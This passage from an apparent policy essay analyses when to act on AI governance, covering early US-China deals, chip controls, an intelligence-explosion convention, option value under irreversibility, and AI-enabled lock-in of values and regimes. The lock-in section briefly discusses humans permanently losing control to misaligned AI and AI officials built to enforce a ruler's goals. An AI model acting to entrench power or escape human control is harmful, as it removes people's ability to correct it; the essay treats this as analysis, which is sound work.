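|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 80% | 8,409 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Forethought shows that, on average, the surplus can only fall with time. If both sides estimate honestly, today's odds are the average of tomorrow's possible odds. The surplus drops faster the further the odds move from even, so a move away from even reduces it more than an equal move towards even would raise it. The leading country may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other country can offer it a larger share to sign now.

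However, the surplus shrinks slowly at first. At 80%, Forethought's formula gives a surplus of about 86% of the original, and the US would still accept an even split. The two governments could therefore spend some time learning without losing much, provided that neither made a sudden breakthrough. "Early or never" is accurate once one side is nearly certain of winning, but it exaggerates how much is lost by waiting before then.

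The case for a deal also depends on how much the two governments dislike risk. If each valued resources in proportion to their amount, neither would gain by giving up the gamble. Leaders who cared mainly about finishing ahead of the other side might prefer to race.

A deal would also be hard to enforce, because no higher authority can make a great power keep its word, and sanctions mean little to a country that is about to become dominant. Forethought suggests that the two parties could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the deal once, or could build AI systems to enforce the terms, though it accepts that such systems would be relatively untested. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals. In the example with A and B, if A would always share and B never would, A could expect only about 6.45 from signing, less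 than the 7.5 it would have without a deal.

Even a deal that both sides kept could be a bad one, because they would have made it before they understood what they were trading. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A good early deal requires the parties to know roughly what the prize is worth but not who will win it. If they wait to learn what it is worth, they will also learn who will win.

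Forethought proposes limits on early deals, such as a cap on the share of future resources that anyone can commit and clauses that cancel a deal if it proves to be badly conceived. Time limits would help too, but the parties might race to gain the stronger position before renegotiating. In the comments on finm's forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), which summarises the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people to interpret them later. Another commenter, OscarD, preferred that the two countries jointly build one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and each have some influence over it. Michael Dickens replied that if the two were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe. Dickens's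 proposal would leave more for later generations to decide, without requiring anyone to divide up future resources now.

### Chips and political openings

Other chances to act depend on who controls something scarce. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so governments that wanted to monitor or limit the training of large models could begin with a short list of suppliers. This gets harder as chips spread, because inspectors would have to find every chip sold without a record, and a new supplier outside the agreement would weaken any threat to withhold chips. But governments can track whether they are losing this chance by counting chip factories and sales.

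Political windows are harder to observe. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the United States has a narrow window to shape norms for AI before China matches its abilities. The argument rests on the assumptions that China will catch up and that a country's influence over norms depends on its technical lead. But if Chinese leaders expect to catch up soon, they may prefer to wait until then to bargain.

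Political opportunities can also return. The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the US to lift its export controls. Singer nevertheless calls 2026 "a much better time". In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

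An opportunity that may return should count for less in the hazard calculation. If a lost opportunity has an even chance of returning soon and with little loss, an *h* of 60% is about as bad as a 30% probability of permanent loss.

### Setting a time for the decision

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed a way to avoid deciding too early or too late in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (February 2026). The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion begins. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and other matters that current law barely covers. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

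A panel of experts would decide when the explosion had begun, using AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. Ideally, no country would yet be far ahead of the others, so a threat such as refusing to supply essential equipment would still matter. But the explosion would have to be close enough for political leaders to take it seriously and for AI systems to help with the negotiations.

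By Forethought's numbers, the timing of the convention would matter a great deal. If it were held when the leading country had an 80% chance of dominating, most of the surplus would still be left to divide, but at 99%, less than a tenth would be. A panel that waited for unmistakable evidence might convene the delegates after the leader had lost most of its reasons to bargain.

MacAskill presents the proposal as unfinished work and concedes several weaknesses. It suits an intelligence explosion that takes months or a few years, because a much faster one could be well under way before the delegates met. It also assumes that the leading country is more than a month ahead. He considers writing substantive rules now the most serious alternative. He prefers the convention because the delegates would know more, and he expects that setting a date for it would encourage people to draft rules beforehand.

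A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what would happen if the explosion never came. Governments might wait for the trigger and neglect the problems caused by ordinary AI progress. Some might also promise generous concessions because they did not expect to have to make them. Governments could avoid the first problem by treating the convention as an addition to ordinary regulation, just as MacAskill describes it as an addition to earlier conferences. The second would arise only at the convention, when the countries that had made those promises might try to withdraw them.

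### The case against building institutions early

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the time for this kind of advance planning has passed. He thinks it is nearly impossible for countries to agree on meaningful international rules before powerful AI arrives. The US builds most of the leading models and can regulate them at home, so it needs little from other countries. It would distrust any process that China led, and smaller powers have too little leverage to start one. Inspections would also give outsiders access to secrets that both the US and China guard closely.

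Governments also disagree about how important AI is. Leicht cites the American plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He thinks a government that understood the stakes would have fought hard over its tier, yet India and the European Union did much less than he would have expected. Opinions also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical measure about consumer markets. When AI became a major political issue, senior politicians reopened settled compromises, and the law nearly failed.

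Leicht expects international rules to be reactions to events. In 1922, four years after the First World War, the Washington Naval Treaty halted an arms race because Britain could no longer afford it and the US had little need for more ships. An AI agreement might similarly follow a serious cyberattack, or a race that had become too expensive for those leading it. He advises experts to write narrow proposals that leaders can adopt separately in a crisis, and to make sure more governments understand AI beforehand. *Carving up the future* likewise recommends writing key documents in advance, because leaders will probably make decisions amid chaos and under enormous time pressure.

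Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well. Chatham House finds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on global AI governance. The US-China dialogue shows that the great powers will talk before a catastrophe, but its agenda is narrow. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange model-testing methods and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. These steps are close to the bilateral deal-making that Leicht thought the US might still accept. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) adds that neither government yet has the institutions to carry such a dialogue through.

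Leicht's evidence is about politics, though, and can't show that reacting will be enough. Naval powers could stop building battleships after several wasteful years and be little worse off. If the first clear warning about AI is itself irreversible, a treaty written afterwards will come too late. His approach works best against dangers whose first warning is harmful but survivable. Preparing drafts is sound advice either way, since drafting takes little effort and commits nobody.

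### Telling a real window from a sales pitch

Advocates of very different policies often claim that a window is closing. *Before parity* calls for the US to use its lead before it disappears. Xiao (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, writes in the state-run *Beijing Review* of "rising risks, narrowing window". Such claims are useful to advocates because people who accept them may stop asking what they could learn by waiting.

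To be believable, a claim that waiting will lose the chance to act must identify what will cause the loss. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that as open-weight models spread, rules that each country has made separately will become harder to align. An outsider can check this by tracking how widely people use the models and how far the two countries' rules have diverged. Rising danger makes an agreement more valuable, but it doesn't by itself remove the chance to reach one, and on Leicht's account it may make an agreement easier to reach.

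The advocate should also be able to estimate how likely the loss is and how bad it would be. The Wire China says that the window "may not stay open for long", but gives no probability. In the release example, a 30% chance of losing the choice would justify acting at once if the chance of danger were 10%, but not if it were 20%. Two people who agree about the window may therefore disagree about whether to hurry if they estimate the danger differently.

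Sometimes a smaller step preserves the opportunity. A developer that fears losing its customers can offer access to its model without publishing the weights, and a government that fears losing its influence can open talks without signing a treaty. Someone who insists on the full, irreversible step should explain why the smaller one would not be enough.

It also helps to ask what an advocate would recommend once the chance to act had passed. The deadline is part of the argument for chip controls if a supporter can name the change in supply that would make them pointless. If the supporter would still want the same controls after that change, the case rests on other reasons, which people can examine without hurrying.

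## Irreversible effects of both development and regulation

While a government waits to regulate AI, companies keep building and deploying it, and some of the effects may be permanent. Some effects of regulation may be permanent too. Environmental economists have dealt with this problem for decades. Pollution can ruin a forest for good, but a power station that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that the unrecoverable spending is a reason to delay the policy, while the lasting damage is a reason to adopt it sooner.

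In his example, a policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it stays in the environment, and 2% of the stock disappears naturally each year. In ten years the government will learn whether the damage per ton is really $10 or $30, which are equally likely. At 4% interest, ending emissions now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the government waits, and acts only if the figure is $30, it saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and suffers $1.243 billion in extra damage, so waiting is better by $87 million.

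Waiting is no longer the better choice if the damage lasts long enough or if the government can recover enough of the policy's cost by repealing it later. If only 1% of the pollution disappears each year, the extra damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act now. It should also act now if it could recover 90% of the cost, and by Pindyck's formula about 75% would be enough.

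In this example, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting. If the two possible figures are $0 and $40 instead of $10 and $30, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, because the government might avoid spending $2 billion on a harmless pollutant. This weakens the argument that deep uncertainty about AI is a reason to regulate quickly. But the result holds only if the government can still adopt the policy in ten years, and some of AI's possible effects could prevent that.

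### What each side can make permanent

The main irreversible effects people attribute to AI development (the first three below) and to its regulation (the last three) differ considerably in how permanent they are.

| Effect | Does it fade? | What would undoing it cost? | Who could undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of know-how | Rarely, though the advantage it gives shrinks as others make the same discovery | Continual enforcement against its use | Governments acting together, and only in part |
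| Dependence on deployed systems | Not by itself, and it may deepen | Retraining, and worse work in the meantime | Employers, schools and governments |
| Catastrophe without recovery | No | No amount is enough | Nobody |
| Rules that outlast their reasons | Sometimes, if the technology moves beyond what they cover | Little on paper, often a lot politically | Legislatures and regulators |
| Industries that never form | Partly, if another country builds them | Years of rebuilding skills and suppliers | Later investors and governments |
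| Benefits lost to people who die meanwhile | New losses stop when the delay ends | No amount is enough | Nobody |

A laboratory can keep a training method secret for a while, but it can't make the method secret again after publishing it or after staff take it to a competitor. Published weights are the extreme case of this. Know-how that exists mainly as practice is easier to lose, because a team that stops building something may lose the ability within a generation.

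It is harder to judge whether dependence on AI can be reversed. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models workers who do a task alone or with AI and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Practice improves their own skill, and relying on AI erodes it. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI, however, they return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32, under the model's default settings. Anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and does badly until they relearn, so few people copy them. A period of cheap AI could therefore leave a population dependent on it even after the price rises again.

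If people relearn twice as fast, the limit rises from 0.32 to 0.49, but the speed at which skills erode doesn't affect it. A government that wanted to keep the change reversible should therefore focus more on retraining than on slowing the loss of skill. But this result comes from theory rather than data, and the workers in Lambiotte's model copy one another without thinking ahead. A hospital or airline could require its staff to practise without AI, which would make return easier than it is in the model.

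A legislature can usually repeal a regulation by an ordinary vote, but companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep it because it deters cheaper competitors. Governments do still change rules, as the EU did when it postponed duties under its AI Act.

Even the prospect of a rule can discourage an industry. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. We can't infer from the fall in patents how many useful implants patients went without, or whether the loss was permanent.

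Nobody can compensate a patient who dies while a treatment is delayed. The number of such patients grows with the length of the delay but stops growing when the delay ends. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born afterwards.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Two economic models of AI adoption give nearly opposite advice because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

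Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not be prone to a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, whether or not anyone uses the technology. A sector should switch when

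extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × total loss if stuck

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disaster-prone, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The total loss includes the damage and the output the sector would have produced with the old technology.

Their illustration starts with *μ* at 20%, *λ* at 5% and *η* at 50%, and assumes damage of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without such damage, *μ* falls to about 8%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, compared with almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

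Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and when output is growing quickly, a short delay loses only a small part of its total future value. This result holds only if the damage would be large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the technology should be adopted faster if it improves faster.

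The delays in the illustration are very long partly because the new technology is no better than the old at first, so nobody gains by switching early. By the paper's formula, the first sector should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and about nine in the faster one. A technology that was much better from the start would justify earlier adoption.

Private firms would adopt the technology too soon in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. Taxing each sector's use at the expected harm its firms ignore would correct both problems. A single tax rate for all sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order. If governments can't set separate taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology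 out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

Gans instead assumes that people discover harm from AI only if they use it. His model has two periods, and the more widely people use AI in the first, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose that AI brings 1 unit of benefit in each period and, if it is harmful, 4 units of damage, and that society values the second period at 90% of the first. With nothing to learn, society should adopt AI only if the chance that it is harmful is below 25%. If society can learn through use and withdraw AI afterwards, it should adopt fully at any chance up to about 39%. (Gans's manuscript has a sign error in the formula for this threshold and would give 61%, but the direction of the effect is the same.) Between 25% and 39%, society expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to find out whether AI is harmful.

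If society can't withdraw AI, the best choice is usually partial adoption. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, society should adopt AI at about 69% of full scale in the first period. With a 27% chance of harm, it should adopt AI at about 45% of full scale, although it would adopt none if there were nothing to learn.

Gans also runs his model with Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning". Under this assumption, the prospect of learning is a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible, but does not affect how much society should adopt at first if adoption is reversible. So whichever way people learn, the prospect of learning favours delay only if adoption is hard to reverse and society would otherwise have adopted AI in full. The case for adopting quickly is strongest when society can discover the harm only by using AI and can withdraw it afterwards.

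Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model will help someone break into a computer. It is much less likely to discover how a chatbot will affect students' motivation, or how a new social media algorithm will affect public debate, because those effects depend on how millions of people respond. Gans mostly has such familiar harms in mind. In his model, society always survives the first period and can use what it has learned, so the model is a poor guide to dangers that could be fatal the first time they appear. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* uses the same reasoning to oppose a pause and recommend small-scale experiments that could reveal harms while there is still time to limit them.

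Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that can scale up a technology but never scale it back, and that learns about the dangers both by expanding and by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to the public, or gains more than the public if things go well. They find that the regulator should cap how far the company can expand in each period, set each cap at the level it would choose itself given what it knows, and adjust later caps as news arrives. If the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, it probably knows something worrying, and its caution benefits the public too.

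This cap gives the best guarantee against whatever the company may privately know or want. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The result assumes the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit, and it doesn't determine where the limit for AI should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature.

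### The option to pass a law later

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI bills now. Rinehart argues that regulators need not hurry just because technology moves faster than law. They hold an option, since they can act today or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. In Rinehart's view, they should therefore weigh a new rule's immediate benefits against the flexibility they would lose by adopting it.

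He adds that much existing law already applies to AI. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant federal regulations, standards and other governance documents, and also points to discrimination cases, consumer protection and the power to recall products. This is his best point, and it doesn't depend on option value, because if existing law already covers a harm, even a fully reversible new statute adds little.

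The argument from options is weaker because Rinehart counts only one set of them. In Pindyck's terms, he includes the unrecoverable cost that waiting avoids but leaves out the lasting damage that waiting allows. In the pollution example, the same omission would make waiting look better by $1.33 billion, when its real advantage is $87 million. If the pollution lasts longer, the omission would lead someone to recommend waiting when the government should act. Deployment can also take options from other people. Once schools have redesigned their teaching around a chatbot, or a company has published a dangerous model, a legislature that waited to regulate may be able to do much less.

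Rinehart also needs to show that passing a bill uses up the option. Legislatures amend laws often, and some rules require little spending that companies couldn't later recover. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would be fairly easy to repeal. It would also produce the information he wants regulators to wait for. Without a rule like this, regulators might wait for years and learn little.

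He anticipates the objection that some risks are too great to justify waiting. He answers that the federal government, not the states, should handle speculative risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". He may well be right about the states, but that point concerns who should act, not when. His case for detection is reasonable only for dangers that would be detected early enough for someone to prevent the harm.

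### Nuclear power

Critics of AI regulation see nuclear power as an industry that excessive caution crippled, and serious evidence supports them. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much faster in the United States than in many other countries, and fell in some, so the technology itself does not force costs up. Giving up reactors can also kill people. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) estimated that replacing reactors mainly with coal caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

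The evidence that safety rules caused the American decline is less clear. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island led to much stricter requirements. Regulation had already tightened by then, but growth in electricity demand had also slowed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Over half of the total cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers, though regulation may have made some of that supervision necessary.

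Nuclear power also shows how early development can close off options. Gans cites work by Kevin Bryan on how military needs favored some reactor designs over others that might have been safer or more efficient. The industry then found it hard to switch designs. Accidents have also had lasting effects, and people still can't live in much of the area around Chernobyl, 40 years after the explosion.

The United States was able to resume building nuclear reactors, but at a high price. Two new reactors in Georgia started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget, partly because the country had lost experienced builders and suppliers. To whatever extent over-regulation caused the long gap in construction, the lost ability to build is expensive to restore, but the deaths from coal smoke cannot be undone. Anyone who uses nuclear power as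 a warning about AI has to weigh these losses against the accidents that strict rules prevented, which nobody can count directly.

### When the asymmetry is real

Supporters of caution often say that a legislature can repeal a bad law but nobody can undo a bad technology. This is true if the technology causes extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. People can still notice and change a mistaken law, even if they do it late and after great harm.

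That difference justifies large sacrifices for a small reduction in risk, but the reduction has to be real. If a rule does 1 unit of harm and extinction would do 10,000, the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. A delay that only moves a 5% risk from this year to next gains one year. If people use that year to reduce the risk to 4%, they save, on average, a hundredth of everything at stake. A rule might also increase the danger by slowing work that would have prevented a deadly pandemic. Both regulating and not regulating could then lead to extinction, so a legislature's ability to repeal the rule later would not be enough to justify adopting it.

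For most other harms, the asymmetry needs evidence. Nearly all large changes are hard to reverse, so under a rule against irreversible change, people in the 18th century would have had to postpone the industrial revolution. Postponing it might have been justified if they could have used the extra time to learn how to avoid its worst effects, but it is not obvious that they could have.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools, even if they turn out to harm learning. "Impossible" is probably too strong, since a school could hold exams on paper, ban the tools in lessons and retrain its teachers, though pupils would still use them at home. The useful questions are how much money and effort this would take and how many pupils would have lost out by then. Rinehart's claim that legislators should hold off on legislating raises a similar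 question about how much effort it would take to amend a particular bill a year after passing it.

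## How lock-in changes the calculation

A school can drop a chatbot it regrets adopting, but mistakes about more advanced AI might last far longer, because AI systems could preserve and enforce whatever their owners had decided. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* that this is possible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

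Under their definition, a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run
- after that time, there is much less uncertainty, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability

Extinction is a lock-in by this definition, and so is space settlers spreading out in different directions, if that leaves them permanently unable to coordinate. The philosopher Toby Ord instead described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on whose abilities count. For example, a dictator who could give up power but never will is able to change the future, yet the future is still predictable.

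Their own definition has a drawback too, as they admit. It puts a ruler's hasty decree in the same category as the considered view of a society that has debated for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. So whether lock-in is bad depends on what people lock in and how carefully they have thought about it.

### How AI could hold a set of goals in place

Rulers have often tried and failed to make their regimes permanent. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Rulers die, their successors want different things, their soldiers rebel and foreign armies invade. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all of these obstacles.

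The founders of a lasting institution would first need an accurate record of what they wanted. A written record leaves gaps. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about gene editing. A digital copy of a human brain, or an AGI that had studied the founders closely, could answer questions about situations the founders never imagined. Keeping several copies would protect the record from decay. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, a majority of three copies will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

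The founders would also need staff who shared their goals. Human officials also want status and safety, but the founders could in principle design AI officials to want only what the institution wants. To do this, they would have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the goals its designers intend. Nobody has solved it yet, as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution, but warn that if people keep building more capable AI without one, humans may permanently lose control to the AI.

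Even well-aligned AI officials might change as they learned. To guard against this, the institution could restart an official's original version whenever a hard case came up, brief several copies in different ways, and let them vote. If some line of thought kept changing their minds, a sufficiently conservative institution could forbid it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy, and then technological progress.

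Finally, the institution would have to survive attack. Assuming it started with uncontested military and economic power, it could build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else, and watch for anyone trying to make weapons of mass destruction, start a rival institution or leave for space. Copies of its records and machines in many places would let it rebuild after a local disaster.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure about keeping AI officials faithful, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. All these claims are about what people could build if they wanted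 to, and perhaps almost nobody would want an institution they could not later change.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical about lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change, and that even software, which never dies, "consistently rots". This is a good reply to the claim that immortality alone would keep values from changing, but a weaker one to the claim that an institution could preserve its values by repeatedly restoring its original officials.

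The assumption of uncontested power is easier to challenge. Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *Liberalism Forever* that no institution in history has had such power. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights all exist partly to prevent it, and they see no obvious path from AGI in a liberal democracy to a single dominant institution. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) similarly argues that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and ignores the institutions that keep a society's values diverse. On the historical point, Finnveden and his co-authors respond that a world government has been technically feasible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence against a future one. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how likely such a government is.

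### Lasting power without a world government

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes several other routes to lock-in. In one, a single country could train an AGI that understands its constitution and aims to enforce it, then build all its police and military robots to obey the constitution. Officials could reload the original AGI to check its successors, as if American judges could bring back James Madison and ask him what he meant.

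Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs would obey it. Those AIs would then be the enforcer that early deals between great powers lack. Verification would depend on future methods for reading an AI's goals from its weights.

Longer lives could also preserve a regime. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. However, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have held power for only about four more years without ageing. If so, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and loyal AI soldiers would help them more than immortality would.

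A regime would need less force if it could choose what new people and AI systems wanted, because it could create a population that sincerely approved of it. Values could also be locked in without a dictator. People may make moral progress partly because each generation grows up with somewhat different views, and parents and companies could end that by designing their successors to agree with them. Individuals might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become permanently certain of his faith and to want to stay that way.

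MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds today. If the variance fell by a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 would put the odds at about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other. That would be a very large change for one century, but later generations would still have a lot to decide. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgment and isn't derived from a model.

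He thinks lasting effects are likely partly because of what he calls lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. They don't need a plan or the technology for permanent rule at the start.

Whether those in power can keep it forever depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, they have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which would total 10,230 years, and they are certain to lose power eventually. But if the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

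This makes it hard to know when to intervene. The point of no return might come in the first ten years, long before anyone could build an institution that lasted forever. If people waited to object until permanent rule was technically possible, the leaders might already control the police, the army and the research needed to make their rule permanent.

### What duration does to the value of waiting

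In an example with invented numbers, a government is choosing a rule for advanced AI. The right rule brings 1 unit of benefit a year and the wrong one brings nothing. The government has a 60% chance of choosing correctly today. If it studies the question for ten years first, its chance rises to 80%, but it gets no benefit in the meantime. Either way, the rule stays in force until a fixed date, and nobody can change it before then.

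| Years until the rule ends | Choose now | Study for ten years first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 100 | 60 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 792 |

Keeping the choice open is worth more the longer a mistake would last. Delay loses 8 units however long the rule lasts, while the better judgment gains 0.2 units per year. The option value is therefore zero up to 40 years, 12 units at 100 years and 192 at 1,000.

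This assumes that a benefit in the distant future counts as much as one today. If the government instead discounts future benefits at 4% a year, as in Pindyck's pollution example, choosing now is worth 15 units and studying first only about 13.5, even if the rule is permanent. Studying first is better at discount rates below about 2.9%. People who disagree about whether lock-in should dominate decisions about AI may really be disagreeing about how much distant generations count.

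Without discounting, a ten-year delay is trivial compared with a rule that lasts a million years, but the risk of losing the choice is not. On average over that time, choosing now is worth 0.6 units a year and studying first is worth 0.8. If a rival might impose a permanent rule worth nothing during the delay, the government should study first only if the chance of that is below 25%. If the rival's rule would do 1 unit of harm a year, the limit falls to about 11%.

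Sometimes the best response is to do something irreversible. Suppose the chance that a harmful rival takes over during the study is 30%. Studying is then worth only 0.26 units a year, and the government should choose now. But suppose it can first adopt a permanent safeguard, perhaps a treaty that stops any one country from dominating the others. The safeguard cuts the chance of a takeover to 5% but permanently reduces value by 0.05 units a year. Studying with the safeguard is worth 0.66 units a year, the best of the three options. The government permanently gives up some freedom so that it can make a more important choice later with better information.

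Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk*, accepts an extreme version of this reasoning, in which an existential catastrophe could in theory be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. Certainty is a demanding condition, and people who want to seize power can easily persuade themselves that their rivals would be worse.

People who try to lock in a good future can overestimate their chance of success. In an example from Goldstein and Salib, a well-meaning group could abolish democracy and, if it succeeded, steer society to a future worth 50% of the best possible. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly achieve 45%. If the group has a 20% chance of succeeding and failure is worth nothing, the expected value of its plan is only 10%.

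### The lock-in paradox

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the "lock-in paradox". He argues that doing nothing would not keep the future open, because the ideologies that brought the greatest military power could eliminate the rest. He therefore suggests measures such as international rules, modelled on competition law, to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

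Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to limit competition between nations might itself lock in its values. He accepts that competition may lead to similar values everywhere in the long run, but he guesses this would happen much faster under central regulators. In the invented case, the safeguard makes studying better than choosing now by only 0.06 units a year. If the treaty's enforcers had even a 4% chance of taking over and doing the same harm as the rival, the government would do better to choose now. Anyone who proposes such an authority therefore has to show that it would be very unlikely to abuse its power.

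Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could be changed only by a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It would fix the procedure and leave the results open. But somebody would still have to choose the procedure, and no choice would be neutral. A rule that protects voting, for example, has to specify who can vote. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create enough AI voters to win.

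Under the definition of lock-in, we can compare such rules by how many long-run outcomes each would leave likely. A ban on world dictatorship would exclude the futures a dictator might choose, but leave open nearly everything that free people might choose. A detailed moral code for everyone would exclude far more. Both are lock-ins, so calling a proposal a lock-in doesn't settle whether to reject it. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill prefers a lock-in with open-minded and exploratory values if some lock-in is going to happen either way.

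A series of short-term agreements might avoid the need for a single great commitment. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes this approach for reaching "viatopia", MacAskill's word for a society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. Delegates to the kind of month-long convention he favours could adopt a constitution that lasts only a year, then renegotiate it with better advice, repeating the process as many times as they need.

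Jacob Watts, commenting on the post, observed that this also describes a world that locks itself in for longer and longer periods. He also noted that the dictators want to keep power throughout, whereas the delegates' motives may change between rounds, so it is less clear why they would keep choosing to deliberate.

### Survival as an option

Bostrom applies option value to humanity as a whole. People may be badly confused about what makes a future good, so it is very valuable to preserve their ability to find out and act on what they learn. He hopes that future people will know more, coordinate better and have more technology and resources, and that their values will not become corrupted.

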